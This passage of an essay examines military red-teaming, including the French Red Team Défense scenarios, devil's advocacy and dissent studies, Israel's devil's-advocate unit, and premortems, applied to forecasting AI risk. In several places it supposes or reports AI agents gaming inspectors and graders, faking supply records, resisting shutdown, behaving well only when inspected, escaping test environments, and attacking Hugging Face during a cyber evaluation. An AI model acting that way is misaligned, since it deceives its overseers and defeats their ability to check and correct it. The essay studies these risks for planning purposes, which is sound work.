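The programme published eight scenarios over four seasons, numbered 0 to 3. Université PSL, the Paris university that ran it, summarised the last six in *Red Team Defense*, *Red Team Defense announces Season 2 scenarios* and *A Final Season for Red Team Defense*. Roussié and colleagues describe the floating nation of season 0, and The Connexion's *Sci-fi writers help French army imagine wars of future* covers the pirates.

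| Season | Scenario | Who or what is the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P-Nation | A floating nation of climate refugees and people who refused government microchips. It raids the land and attacks industrial sites to survive |
| 0 | Barbary Pirates 3.0 | Pirates who use deepfakes |
| 1 | Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold | Rival virtual communities that no longer share a common reality, plus the threat of a bioterrorist attack |
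| 1 | The Sublime Porte Reopens | An expansionist junta, in a war of very fast missiles and the fortresses that stop them |
| 2 | After the Carbon Night | Rebels in a jungle, while strict energy limits hamper the French force |
| 2 | An Ecosystem War | Nature itself, after biogenetic interventions get out of control |
| 3 | The Space Rush | Governments and companies that compete for resources in space and end up fighting |
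| 3 | Facing the Hydra | An army of ordinary people whose brain implants give them military skills at once |

Conflict between states is central only to the missile war and to the space race, which also involves companies. The French writers therefore moved well away from state rivalry, but none of the eight synopses has an AI system that pursues its own aims or escapes its operators' control. Evidently, writers can drop rival governments as the main threat and still find many threats other than AI.

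In *Facing the Hydra*, implants let people in an enemy army acquire skills instantly and, later, communicate almost as a single organism. The synopsis specifies that the implants have no influence on the wearer's will, so the enemy is still the people wearing them, and the technology only makes them more effective.

*An Ecosystem War*, which the ministry presented in June 2022, comes closest to a loss-of-control story. People alter living things for specific purposes, and the effects become disastrous and uncontrollable. Deadly green zones spread across the whole area of operations, so the armed forces have to contain the disaster while operating inside it. *La Red Team Défense dévoile ses nouveaux scénarios de menaces* (Ministère des Armées, 2022) calls it a "green Chernobyl".

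No enemy has to intend any of this, so the problem would remain even without the rival state. The outside writers introduced the threat, but "the living world" was one of the season's two set themes, and it is unclear from the programme's summaries who chose that theme. The idea wasn't wholly new, since American intelligence had listed engineered pandemics among existential risks a year earlier, but treating runaway biology as terrain that soldiers must cross and hold was more original.

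*An Ecosystem War* is about losing control of a technology, but it contains nothing like misalignment. Much of its plot would still work if software agents replaced the organisms. A ministry might release agents to repair its networks, find that they had spread into systems nobody meant them to touch, and have to fight a campaign while depending on those systems. But unlike plants, agents could behave well during inspections and badly afterwards, or learn what the people fighting them are planning.

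Timing partly explains the absence of AI, because the programme had presented six of the eight scenarios before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The brief to take the enemy's point of view and the demand for plausibility may explain more. A lack of imagination is an unlikely cause, since Romain Lucazeau, who wrote for season 1, had already published *Latium*, a long novel about intelligent machines that outlive humanity.

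A later set of French scenarios, published by the cybersecurity conference Forum INCYBER (2024), includes AI systems getting out of control and crashing financial markets. In the worst case, people withdraw their money en masse and the public loses trust in every application of AI. So by then the idea of AI getting out of control was plausible enough for a French security audience, at least in a financial setting.

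The other comes from five students who modelled their work on the Red Team. In *Scénario disruptif dans le domaine de l'ingénierie des systèmes de défense*, d'Ailhaud de Brisis, Bœuf and colleagues (2025) considered several futures and chose one about decision-making AI and a contest over lithium in Antarctica. The scenario opens in 2028 in an Amazon warehouse near Metz, where an AI system runs deliveries across France and the staff has fallen from 4,000 to under 200. Electric vehicles replace the company's lorries, lithium runs short, and a fictional Chinese ministry considers deposits under the Antarctic ice. AI was central from the start, and the students framed it through rivalry, naming China openly and introducing AI as a possible "lever of domination" in the international system.

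### Classified scenarios

Part of the French work is secret, as the Ministère des Armées repeated in *Menaces du futur* (2023). Fayet and Férey report that the team developed further scenarios that remain classified. According to ITPro, officials said at the outset that the secrecy was meant to avoid giving adversaries ideas.

If officials apply that reason consistently, the published scenarios are a skewed sample. A story about pirates with deepfakes reveals little. But an adversary would learn which weaknesses to exploit from a story in which French commanders can't shut down their own targeting software, if the engineers who maintain that software helped write it. A ministry is therefore more likely to withhold a loss-of-control scenario than most others, provided it is detailed enough to be useful. However, the published record would look the same if the blue team had found the idea far-fetched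 or nobody had proposed it.

The same goes for the CIA. A researcher can fairly say that the known memos and published synopses contain no AI system acting on its own, but not that the teams never thought of one. That would make the same mistake as the panel's reasoning about submarines, in the opposite direction, by drawing a conclusion from missing evidence.

Secrecy also makes it harder to judge how good contrarian teams are. Outsiders could check Team B's bomber forecast only years later, and Gerber published her account of Central Command's red team more than a decade after she served on it. Engineers at AI companies who could point out mistakes in a classified scenario usually don't get to see it.

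### Did anyone use the French scenarios?

*Renseignement dans les safe spheres* (2022), a note from CDEC, the French Army's doctrine centre, considers how to gather intelligence inside the virtual communities of *Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold*. In that scenario, soldiers have no access to the dissident communities and work within a digital sphere of their own. The note compares such spaces to the "grey zones" in which states pressure one another without open war. An analyst had derived a working problem from fiction, which was roughly the purpose of the programme behind the scenario.

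Fayet and Férey found a mixed reception. Foresight staff told them that the project had loosened up the hierarchy and usefully provoked it on neglected subjects such as the environment and cognitive warfare. But the scenarios had not reached the whole ministry. Some officials thought 2030–2060 too distant, and Fayet and Férey saw a gap in French planning ten to fifteen years ahead. They also criticised the refusal to name real adversaries, which leaves officers reading about Troy and Carthage to work out which country they should worry about.

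That refusal to name a real rival may have been an advantage when the subject is AI, because readers have less reason to assume that every malfunction is a foreign attack. Fayet and Férey are surely right that it also makes the scenario easier to put aside.

Roussié and colleagues, who are part of the programme, are somewhat generous about its influence. They link *P-Nation* to the ministry's growing interest in climate, citing a January 2021 report on armed forces and the climate and a new defense energy strategy. But by their own dates, the ministry presented the strategy about four months before the report, and so before *P-Nation* came out in December 2020. *P-Nation* may have sharpened a concern the ministry already had.

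Sangar (2025) makes a sharper criticism, about the scenarios' effect on the public. *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, a post for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that the scenarios promote "exceptionalist militarism", in which armed forces justify a larger role by presenting themselves as uniquely able to deal with existential threats. Sangar, a political scientist at Sciences Po Lille, developed the argument at length in a journal article, *How military forecasting projects can promote exceptionalist militarism*. His main example is *Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold*, in which civilian government crumbles and soldiers spend years disabling the most virulent communities. The ministry also published its scenarios with videos and illustrations, and the first book became a bestseller.

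The *Chronicle* fits his description well. *After the Carbon Night* and *Facing the Hydra* fit it less well, since the soldiers in the first may run out of energy before they can rescue anyone, and the second ends with questions the army can't yet answer. Sangar's post also relies on sales and friendly press coverage, which show that the stories reached people but not that they made anyone want a more powerful army.

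Michaud (2025), in *The French army's Red Team program*, reads the stories more favourably, though he wasn't answering Sangar's post. He thinks the stories describe imaginary dangers so that soldiers will act early enough to prevent them, and that the stories succeed when they don't come true. Their success is very hard to measure, because most science fiction doesn't come true anyway.

Sangar's argument implies, though he doesn't say so, that a contrarian team inside a defense ministry may skip the threat of a misaligned AI model because the ministry would have no role in dealing with it. A ministry of armed forces has most use for studying threats that armed forces can act on. Troops can evacuate a city or hold off pirates, but the best time to deal with a misaligned model is during its development, and the people who could do so work for a company or a regulator.

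In *DrOID 2023* (2023), the Ministère des Armées described that year as the end of the programme's "exploratory phase". The procurement agency launched the programme's successor, Radar, on 7 November 2024. According to the ministry's *Anticipation stratégique* (2024), students, engineers, business leaders and people from the arts would work through an immersive dystopian scenario called "France Fiction 2034". The new scenario is set only ten years ahead, in the gap that Fayet and Férey had pointed out.

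*Strategic agility*, by Chaker and Langlois-Berthelot, describes Radar differently, as a programme that searches scientific publications and patents for early signs of disruption. Chaker is the procurement agency's director for strategic anticipation, so this is an insider's account. In it, the Red Team imagines possible futures and Radar checks whether any of them has already begun in a laboratory. If Radar works that way, it might pick up research on misaligned models that a team of novelists would miss, provided someone includes the topic in its searches.

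### How findings get lost

Gerber's examples from 2013, on Afghanistan and Syria, come from a team that worked inside the headquarters and could read the plans, but no one had to act on its findings.

An objection about AI could easily go the same way. Suppose a red team tells a headquarters that its supply agent might not shut down when ordered. The planners agree that this is possible, but the plan is due on Friday, nobody has ordered an alternative, and the commander's briefing has space for only three risks, all of which involve the enemy. They put the objection in an annex. Nobody has suppressed it, and there will be a record of the warning if the agent later fails to shut down.

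Gerber heard two complaints from planners that help explain this. They feared that constant questioning would slow them down and damage cooperation within the team. She answers that a bad assumption found during a war causes far more delay than one found in a briefing room, and that the purpose of a challenge is to give commanders better grounds for confidence. Her first answer is persuasive for assumptions that turn out to be wrong, but less so for the larger number that turn out to be fine, which also take time to check.

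The US Army once trained people for this work at the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. It founded the school in 2004, after planners for Iraq had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and failed to foresee the insurgency and sectarian violence. According to Fayet and Férey, the training centred on three questions: "What if I'm wrong?", "What do I know?" and "How do I know it?"

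One of its techniques, Five Will Get You Twenty-Five, gives people a way to raise unpopular ideas. Each person writes an idea on an unsigned card. The group passes the cards around, and each new holder scores the idea from one to five. After five rounds, the group discusses the ideas with the highest totals, out of a possible 25. A captain who suspects that the supply agent is faking its records can put that idea in front of a colonel without having to be the first to say it. The method protects the captain better than the idea, which will score badly and be dropped if nobody else takes it seriously.

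Two years after the school closed, Fayet and Férey reported that the Biden administration had decided on new funding starting in 2024. The money, if it arrived, doesn't seem to have brought the school back. Gerber wrote in January 2026 that the school has no designated successor and that what remains of the training is scattered across service schools and online modules.

Gerber makes four proposals. All planners should learn to test assumptions, starting with as little as two hours in basic training. Commands that continually plan for major contingencies, such as those for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, should have permanent red-team capability, while others, such as Africa Command, might manage with outside reviews. Every plan update should include a mandatory check of the plan's core assumptions. Planners should also use forecasts to recognize when evidence starts to count against an assumption,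 and then reopen it.

Two hours of training can teach an officer what an unstated assumption is, but not how an AI agent might learn to satisfy its inspectors instead of supplying the fleet, so a command would still need someone who knows the technology. The compulsory check looks more valuable, especially if combined with a rule Gerber would borrow from the intelligence agencies. She says that since officials revised Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2015, the agencies' analysts have had to identify core assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they set those alternatives aside. She wants commanders to receive red-team findings routinely, and planners to write down their reasons for rejecting them.

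For the supply agent, the planners would have to list "we can shut it down" among the plan's core assumptions. They could agree on what would count against it, such as a failed shutdown drill or a report from the manufacturer that a similar agent had escaped its test environment. If such a report arrived, they would have to reopen the plan and tell the commander. They could still decide to keep the agent running, but one of them would have to sign a statement of the reasons.

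## Devil's advocacy: assigned and sincere dissent

Making planners sign their reasons is also a good way to finish a round of devil's advocacy. The full procedure has five steps:

1. The group writes down its prevailing judgment in a sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. The advocate lists the assumptions behind that judgment.
3. She picks the assumption that would do the most damage if it failed, and builds the strongest case she can against it.
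4. She presents the case to the people who will decide, while they can still change course.
5. The group answers in writing, stating which points it accepts, which it rejects and why.

In September 2023, for example, Israel's leaders mostly believed that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study from the American research centre IDA, identifies two assumptions that supported this belief: that Hamas was content to preside over modest economic growth, and that it lacked the strength for a large attack.

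An advocate could have challenged the first by arguing that events outside Gaza had given Hamas a reason to fight soon, and the second by collecting reports of Hamas's training. Israeli leaders' answer to those reports was that the military activity was aspirational or just for show. But an official who has to put that answer in writing may also have to explain how he knows.

Researchers often compare devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, a similar method. A Macmillan textbook explains that a devil's advocate raises counterarguments to test an idea, while group members using dialectical inquiry also propose an alternative. For example, a devil's advocate would argue that a plan to rush an AI agent into service will fail, while someone using dialectical inquiry would also have to write a slower plan.

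### Experiments with assigned critics

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan ran one of the best-known comparisons. They gave small groups of business students a strategic problem to solve. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and some talked until they reached a consensus. Both kinds of debate produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier, more eager to keep working together, and more willing to accept their group's decisions, which matters if the same people have to carry out the plan.

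Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, investigated why debate helped by comparing each group's work with the average of its members' individual work. Groups that used either form of debate did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. Apparently debate drew out what the more capable members knew, much of which went unused in the consensus groups.

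The advantage over consensus extended beyond students. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) followed fast-advancing middle managers over time and found that debate again led to better decisions.

A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy did better than an "expert" approach, in which decision-makers receive one adviser's recommendation and nobody argues against it. Valacich and Schwenk later wrote in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that more than twenty years of research showed that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry beat unopposed expert advice. This comparison is useful because commanders often receive a single recommendation, but unopposed advice is a fairly weak baseline.

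Researchers have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to finish their plans.

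*The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports contrary evidence from two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a business game. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than devil's advocacy or consensus, and participants also liked it more, contrary to earlier experiments. The better method may depend on the task, so a defense staff has no strong reason to insist on one.

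### Whether the critic means it

An assigned critic is better than none. To compare assigned critics with people who really disagree, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth kept the arguments the same and changed only why someone made them.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the experiment, in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that she thought came from other people, but that the experimenters had written in advance. On the first ballot, she learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. A third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was B's true opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

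Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what others had written. B's arguments were identical in both versions, so any difference had to come from what participants believed about B.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of this kind, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of further support for their initial view. Participants in that study didn't know what the advocate privately believed, which might have explained the result. So Nemeth and colleagues tried three versions, in which participants knew that the advocate agreed with the position she was defending, knew that she disagreed with it, or didn't know her view. This time they measured the number and quality of participants'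 solutions.

The authentic dissenter did better than all three advocates, even the one who believed her own argument and differed from the dissenter mainly in having been assigned the role. It seems that assigning someone to disagree can weaken the effect of her disagreement even when she means it.

Nemeth gives part of the explanation in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She says that people who truly believe something different stimulate our own thinking, but that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. A colonel who believes that a supply agent is falsifying its records will keep finding reasons when his colleagues press him, and will probably raise the matter again next week, whereas one assigned to argue the point for an afternoon can stop when he reaches the end of his notes. By then his colleagues have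 answered every objection they heard and thought of several new arguments for their plan. They may well leave more confident, though they have learned little about whether the agent is falsifying its records.

Confidence also affects what information a group looks for next. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, while in others one member disagreed. The researchers also varied whether groups used devil's advocacy, and observed whether groups mostly sought information supporting the option they already favoured.

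Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. The effect seemed to work partly by changing the groups' confidence, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues identified as an important mediator. If a devil's-advocacy exercise makes a group more confident, the group may then request only reports that agree with it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes it will check the evidence afterward.

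A headquarters that has a sincere dissenter should therefore listen to that person before it assigns a devil's advocate. If everyone agrees, an assigned advocate is still better than none. Both conclusions come from studies of groups whose members could disagree without risking a posting or a promotion. The studies scored the groups' assumptions, solutions and searches, which doesn't show whether dissent would have made them better at predicting a war.

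### The American proposal

American intelligence officials raised similar doubts about assigned critics long before these experiments, when William Colby proposed a permanent challenge mechanism after the surprise of the October 1973 war. Marchio, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, quotes a prediction in an early memo that everyone would want such a mechanism and then quarrel over the details.

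Colby's staff spent much of 1974 studying devil's advocacy, and the study they finished that November drew mainly on interviews with current and former managers. Some expected an advocate to take more and more extreme positions. Others pointed out that many papers had very tight deadlines. One official asked what policymakers should do with a counter-case that the agency had no reason to think correct.

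A former head of CIA analysis thought the role George Ball played in the Johnson administration might work once but not as a general practice. Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against American policy in Vietnam. According to Marchio, senior officials repeatedly dismissed his arguments. Ball sincerely opposed the escalation, so treating him as the administration's devil's advocate may have made it easier for officials to listen politely and continue the policy.

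George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for national estimates, made the best objection to having an advocate oppose every paper. He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but it is rash to assume they always are. If analysts get most judgments right, such an advocate will usually be wrong, and readers will soon start skipping her section.

Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, thought a challenger could help analysts whose expertise had made them overlook something. He wanted the challenger to be a person or group with different preconceptions who didn't read every piece of current intelligence. In January 1975 he forwarded a review of the recent Cyprus crisis that called for devil's advocacy and criticised analysts for their familiar belief that reason would prevail in the end.

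The following month, General Samuel Wilson sent Colby a compromise that answered much of Carver's objection. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only when a paper was unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious harm if wrong. The officer would follow the paper from beginning to end, dissenting and collecting dissents from others. In the most dangerous cases, the director or the intelligence board would receive a written report.

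Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it. The staff study had observed that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real effect, which probably explains much of what happened. The idea was still used occasionally. A 1977 CIA monograph described one national estimate on which devil's advocacy had proved "very useful", though it recommended reserving the method for important questions with substantial uncertainty, which would easily include a forecast about AGI.

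### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

According to Al Majalla, Israeli military intelligence did create a permanent office, the Department of Control, in 1974, on the recommendation of the committee that investigated the previous year's surprise attack. The department is better known by the Aramaic phrase usually written Ipcha Mistabra, meaning that the opposite turned out to be true. Its staff check and contradict assessments from the other branches.

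In the three weeks before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the unit's head warned four times that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent written notes on 21 and 26 September, and made the same argument at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment on 26 September and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. He thought Hamas had reason to act because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery.

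The account comes from Israel's Channel 12, which quoted a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, nearly two months after the attack. By then he had an obvious interest in showing that he had warned people. But he gave exact dates and said the notes had gone to all the military and political decision-makers, so many people could have contradicted him. It seems reasonable to accept that he challenged the prevailing view. The quoted passages explain why Hamas might fight, which is less useful to a commander than knowing where or how.

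Sincere dissenters did supply some of that detail. Hanauer and Connell describe a military intelligence sergeant, known as "V", who emailed senior intelligence officers in late September or early October. She warned that Hamas had trained forces to carry out an attack plan called "Jericho Wall". A lieutenant colonel responded to her warnings by saying, "It sounds imaginary to me." Superiors also ignored border sentries who had reported preparations for a large attack. Hanauer and Connell blame a rigid hierarchy in which officers stifled dissent, especially from women.

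Israel therefore had both kinds of dissent, and neither worked. This is consistent with Nemeth's experiments but shows a limit to applying them. Her participants read an argument from someone of roughly equal standing, whereas the sergeant had to persuade officers who could stop listening to her.

The unit's head had rank, but his job required him to disagree, so readers of his notes may have found it hard to tell a real alarm from the unit's routine work. His letter suggests that he believed the warning. In that respect he resembles Nemeth's advocate who agreed with the assigned position and still had less effect than an unassigned dissenter.

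A single failure can't show that the unit was useless. Judging the unit would require knowing how often it had raised alarms before and how many were right, and little of that is public. In *Intelligence Supervision*, Michael (2024) reviewed a Hebrew history of the unit published the year before and called the book singular.

An expert committee later concluded that the surprise didn't come from a lack of information. According to the official summary quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, the available intelligence could and should have led to an alert. The army's first investigations had left out its handling of reports since 2018 that Hamas intended to launch a wide-scale attack. The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel* reports that the chief of staff appointed a retired general to examine that handling. Hanauer and Connell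 found that Israeli intelligence had few processes that could credibly challenge established assumptions, even though this unit had existed for almost fifty years.

### An AI example in both directions

Suppose a group of defense planners agrees that "the main danger is that China gets there first." Like the earlier sentence about AGI, this one takes the winner's advantage and control for granted. It also assumes that AI progress will continue long enough for anyone to get there.

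An advocate could attack the assumptions about progress and advantage with the plateau scenario from *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios by the European think tank CFG. In it, developers run out of high-quality data, and extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. AI agents do well at narrow jobs but lose track during long ones. Investors lose interest. Policymakers and defense analysts come to believe that AI won't provide a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race largely fades. If that happened, a government that had cut safety testing and other defense programmes to finish first would have given up a great deal for a modest lead.

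She could instead attack the assumption about control, starting from RAND's and CNAS's warnings. CFG adds that geopolitical rivalry raises the risk of losing control because it encourages superficial shortcuts. She could then argue that trying harder to beat China makes the main danger worse.

She shouldn't put both arguments into one case, because an AI that can't finish a long task is unlikely to outwit the people trying to contain it, and the planners would spend the meeting on the contradiction. But if she chooses the plateau, the planners may hear an excellent challenge to their view of China and nothing about loss of control.

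The same devil's advocate might instead work in an office whose staff agree that "advanced AI will escape control." Their judgment also depends on continued progress. It further assumes that future systems will have aims that conflict with their owners' and enough skill to escape, and that nobody will stop them in time.

She can also use the plateau here. An agent that gets sidetracked on websites would have to escape, copy itself and stay hidden, which is a very long task. In one of CFG's endings, AI is just another everyday tool by 2029. She could add CNAS's own caveats about laboratory experiments and models' ability to escape.

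She could instead argue that people are the main danger. In CFG's other plateau ending, a research collective removes the safeguards from a freely available model without making it less capable. Hackers use the altered versions to attack small companies and local governments, and nobody can recall a model already on the internet. The AI does what its users want throughout. An office that spent its whole budget on preventing AI from escaping would be badly prepared for this.

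The staff would then have to answer the advocate in writing, and by the autumn of 2026 they would have good evidence to cite. In CFG's plateau scenario, general agents still have trouble with long-term planning in early 2026, and progress has flattened further by the end of the year. That fits poorly with the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The advocate would have to argue for a later plateau or explain why an attack during a cyber evaluation is weak evidence of what agents can do elsewhere.

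The two groups might even argue over the same fact. CFG expects AI systems to learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering the task, and treats this as one reason progress stalls. METR found that a similar interest in the scorer was behind the July attack. An advocate among the China planners could cite such behaviour as a sign that the technology is less useful than they think. The staff worried about escape would cite it as evidence of misalignment. Both could be right, since a system that does its assigned job badly can still be very good at getting round the people who check it.

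The procedure favours neither future. The advocate attacks whatever the group believes, and she may argue brilliantly for something false. Nemeth's findings suggest that both groups would do better to invite someone who sincerely holds the opposing view. The planners could hear from an engineer who fears losing control of the systems she builds, and the other office could hear from a researcher who expects progress to stall.

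Neither the known CIA memos nor the published French scenarios used formal devil's advocacy on where AI is heading. In his article for the Stimson Center, Bray argued for his own proposal, and nobody had assigned him to oppose a stated forecast. Defense staffs may have used formal devil's advocacy privately.

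## Premortems: reasoning back from an imagined failure

An assigned critic has less effect when her colleagues know she is playing a part. A premortem avoids some of this problem by asking everyone to explain the imagined failure, so nobody has to be the dissenter. A person with a real doubt can write it down as one of the explanations.

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for project teams. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he argued that many projects fail because people who know a plan's weaknesses are reluctant to mention them while there is still time.

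### Klein's procedure

Once the group knows the plan, the exercise takes about an hour and has five steps:

1. The leader announces as a fact that the plan has failed disastrously. In the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a summary of an earlier book by Klein, the leader looks into a crystal ball that shows the disaster but not its cause.
2. Each person spends about three minutes alone writing down every reason for the failure, including reasons that would normally seem impolite.
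3. The leader goes round the table, starting with the project manager. Each person reads out one new reason per turn until the lists run out.
4. The group picks the two or three reasons that worry it most.
5. The group changes the plan to deal with those, meets again about the others, and rereads the list every three or four months to see whether any of them is starting to happen.

The fourth step comes from the Weather Service's summary. Klein's 2007 article doesn't include it, and has the project manager simply review the whole list afterwards. Klein also teaches a technique for ranking failures, called "Racking & Stacking", in ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*.

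Because participants write separately before anyone speaks, the first speaker can't set the subject for everyone else. Klein doesn't explain why the project manager reads first, but it probably helps junior staff to hear the person in charge admit a way the plan could fail.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing to give military air-campaign planners some advanced algorithms. During the premortem, a man who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on certain laptops used in the field, so the software would take hours when users needed quick results. The developers had already built a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut, and Klein says the project was highly successful.

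In that case, people in the room already knew the problem and the solution. A premortem works well for bringing out such knowledge, but it can't bring out what nobody present knows. That is a serious limit if no one on a planning staff has watched an AI model cheat on a test.

### What the 30 per cent measured

Advocates of premortems often cite a 30 per cent figure from an experiment that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. Klein wrote that imagining an event had already happened made people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Collins corrects this in *The premortem*, explaining that the researchers found people gave about 30 per cent more reasons, but didn't assess how good those reasons were. If a premortem leads a group to list thirteen causes of failure instead of ten, the extra three may all be bad.

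A premortem also changes two things at once, which makes it easy to credit the wrong one. It replaces "Our strategy might fail by 2029", which is uncertain and looks ahead, with "It is 2029 and our strategy has failed", which is certain and looks back. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need a third wording that is certain but still looks ahead, such as "Our strategy will definitely fail by 2029". If the third wording produced as many reasons for failure as the second, looking back would have added nothing.

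Collins describes a comparison between an event that has certainly happened and one that may happen. The two differ in certainty as well as timing, so the 30 per cent difference can't be credited to looking back alone. A facilitator who softens the announcement to "let's imagine this might have failed" may be removing the certainty that makes the exercise work.

### Effects on confidence

In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem against other ways of evaluating a plan. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

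Veinott and colleagues attributed the fall in confidence to treating the failure as certain and concentrating on reasons for it. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident, and we can't tell from the students' ratings whether the plan would have worked. The later rise in confidence is also hard to interpret. Good solutions would justify it, but a group can also feel better simply because it has done the exercise. The UK Ministry of Defence warns of this effect with token challenges.

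A smaller experiment suggests that imagining failure matters, not just certainty about the outcome. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to evaluate a university's plan for getting people to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Some imagined that the plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Both imagined outcomes were certain and in the past, but only the students who imagined failure differed in confidence from those who did the unrelated task.

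Keysor and colleagues also compared students who did a premortem alone with students who did one in a group, and found no significant difference in confidence. With 43 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Better reasons and better results

The best evidence that premortems improve the quality of reasons comes from a 2016 study by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming.

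According to Collins, a panel of senior faculty scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced them. Premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both measures, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project that ran into trouble its managers had missed, and premortem teams were better at spotting it.

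The dissertation version of this research, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, points out that a team implicitly accepts any risk it fails to identify. The planners who assume that whoever builds AGI can direct it thus accept the risk that the builder can't. But experienced engineers could understand the torpedo teams' problem from their own careers, and officers asked about misaligned AI would mostly lack that advantage.

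None of this shows that a project went better because of a premortem. A field test with 52 Army cadets comes closer. The cadets worked in teams on six exercises with tight time limits, using a premortem for half and a standard military method of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the task. This is evidence of better performance, but the cadets found out during the exercise whether their plan worked, while a defense ministry may wait years to find out whether an AI strategy works.

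Other results are less encouraging. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, 68 people in ten teams did premortems early in a year-long project. On average, the teams found 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main reasons was that their games were too complicated, yet few teams simplified them.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy-football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, while others imagined success, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but did not affect whether people acted to improve their results.

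It also made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Participants in these studies worked on personal predictions and goals, so the effect may be weaker in a military staff. If it does carry over, planners explaining the failure of an AI strategy will tend to write about Chinese spies, late chip deliveries and budget cuts. This would push a premortem towards rivalry between states even when the facilitator had not specified a cause.

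Planners can also blame a misaligned AI as if it were an outside cause. A planner who writes "the AI turned on us" names a dramatic cause without saying who connected the AI or why nobody noticed. The UK ministry's version of the method helps here because participants have to trace each cause back to a decision in their own plan.

Organisations that use premortems regularly tend to like them. EFCOG, a group of US energy contractors, reviewed almost eight years of use in *The Use of Premortem Techniques in Risk Identification* (2017) and concluded that the technique, which took half a day of a project team's time, identified risks far more efficiently than others did. The contractors had chosen the method themselves, and they judged it by how many risks they found for the effort.

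### "It is 2029 and our military AI strategy has failed"

A facilitator reads this sentence to ten members of a defense planning staff, and they start writing. The sentence doesn't specify the kind of failure, so they can blame anyone or anything. The head of the programme writes that he set deployment dates to match Chinese announcements. The budget officer writes that Congress paid for the models and cut the money for testing them. An intelligence analyst writes that China copied the best model within months.

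Someone might also write that the supply agents had learned to satisfy their inspectors while ships went short of parts, and that nobody could remove the agents. The chance that someone writes this depends on who takes part. The following numbers are illustrative.

If each of the ten people has an independent 5 per cent chance of naming misaligned AI, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one person names it.

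| Who is in the room | Calculation | Chance that someone names misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people who think exactly alike, each with a 5% chance | 0.05 | 5% |
| Ten people who think independently, each with a 5% chance | 1 − 0.95^10 | About 40% |
| Twenty people who think independently, each with a 5% chance | 1 − 0.95^20 | About 64% |
| Ten independent people, two with a 30% chance and eight with a 5% chance | 1 − (0.70^2 × 0.95^8) | About 67% |

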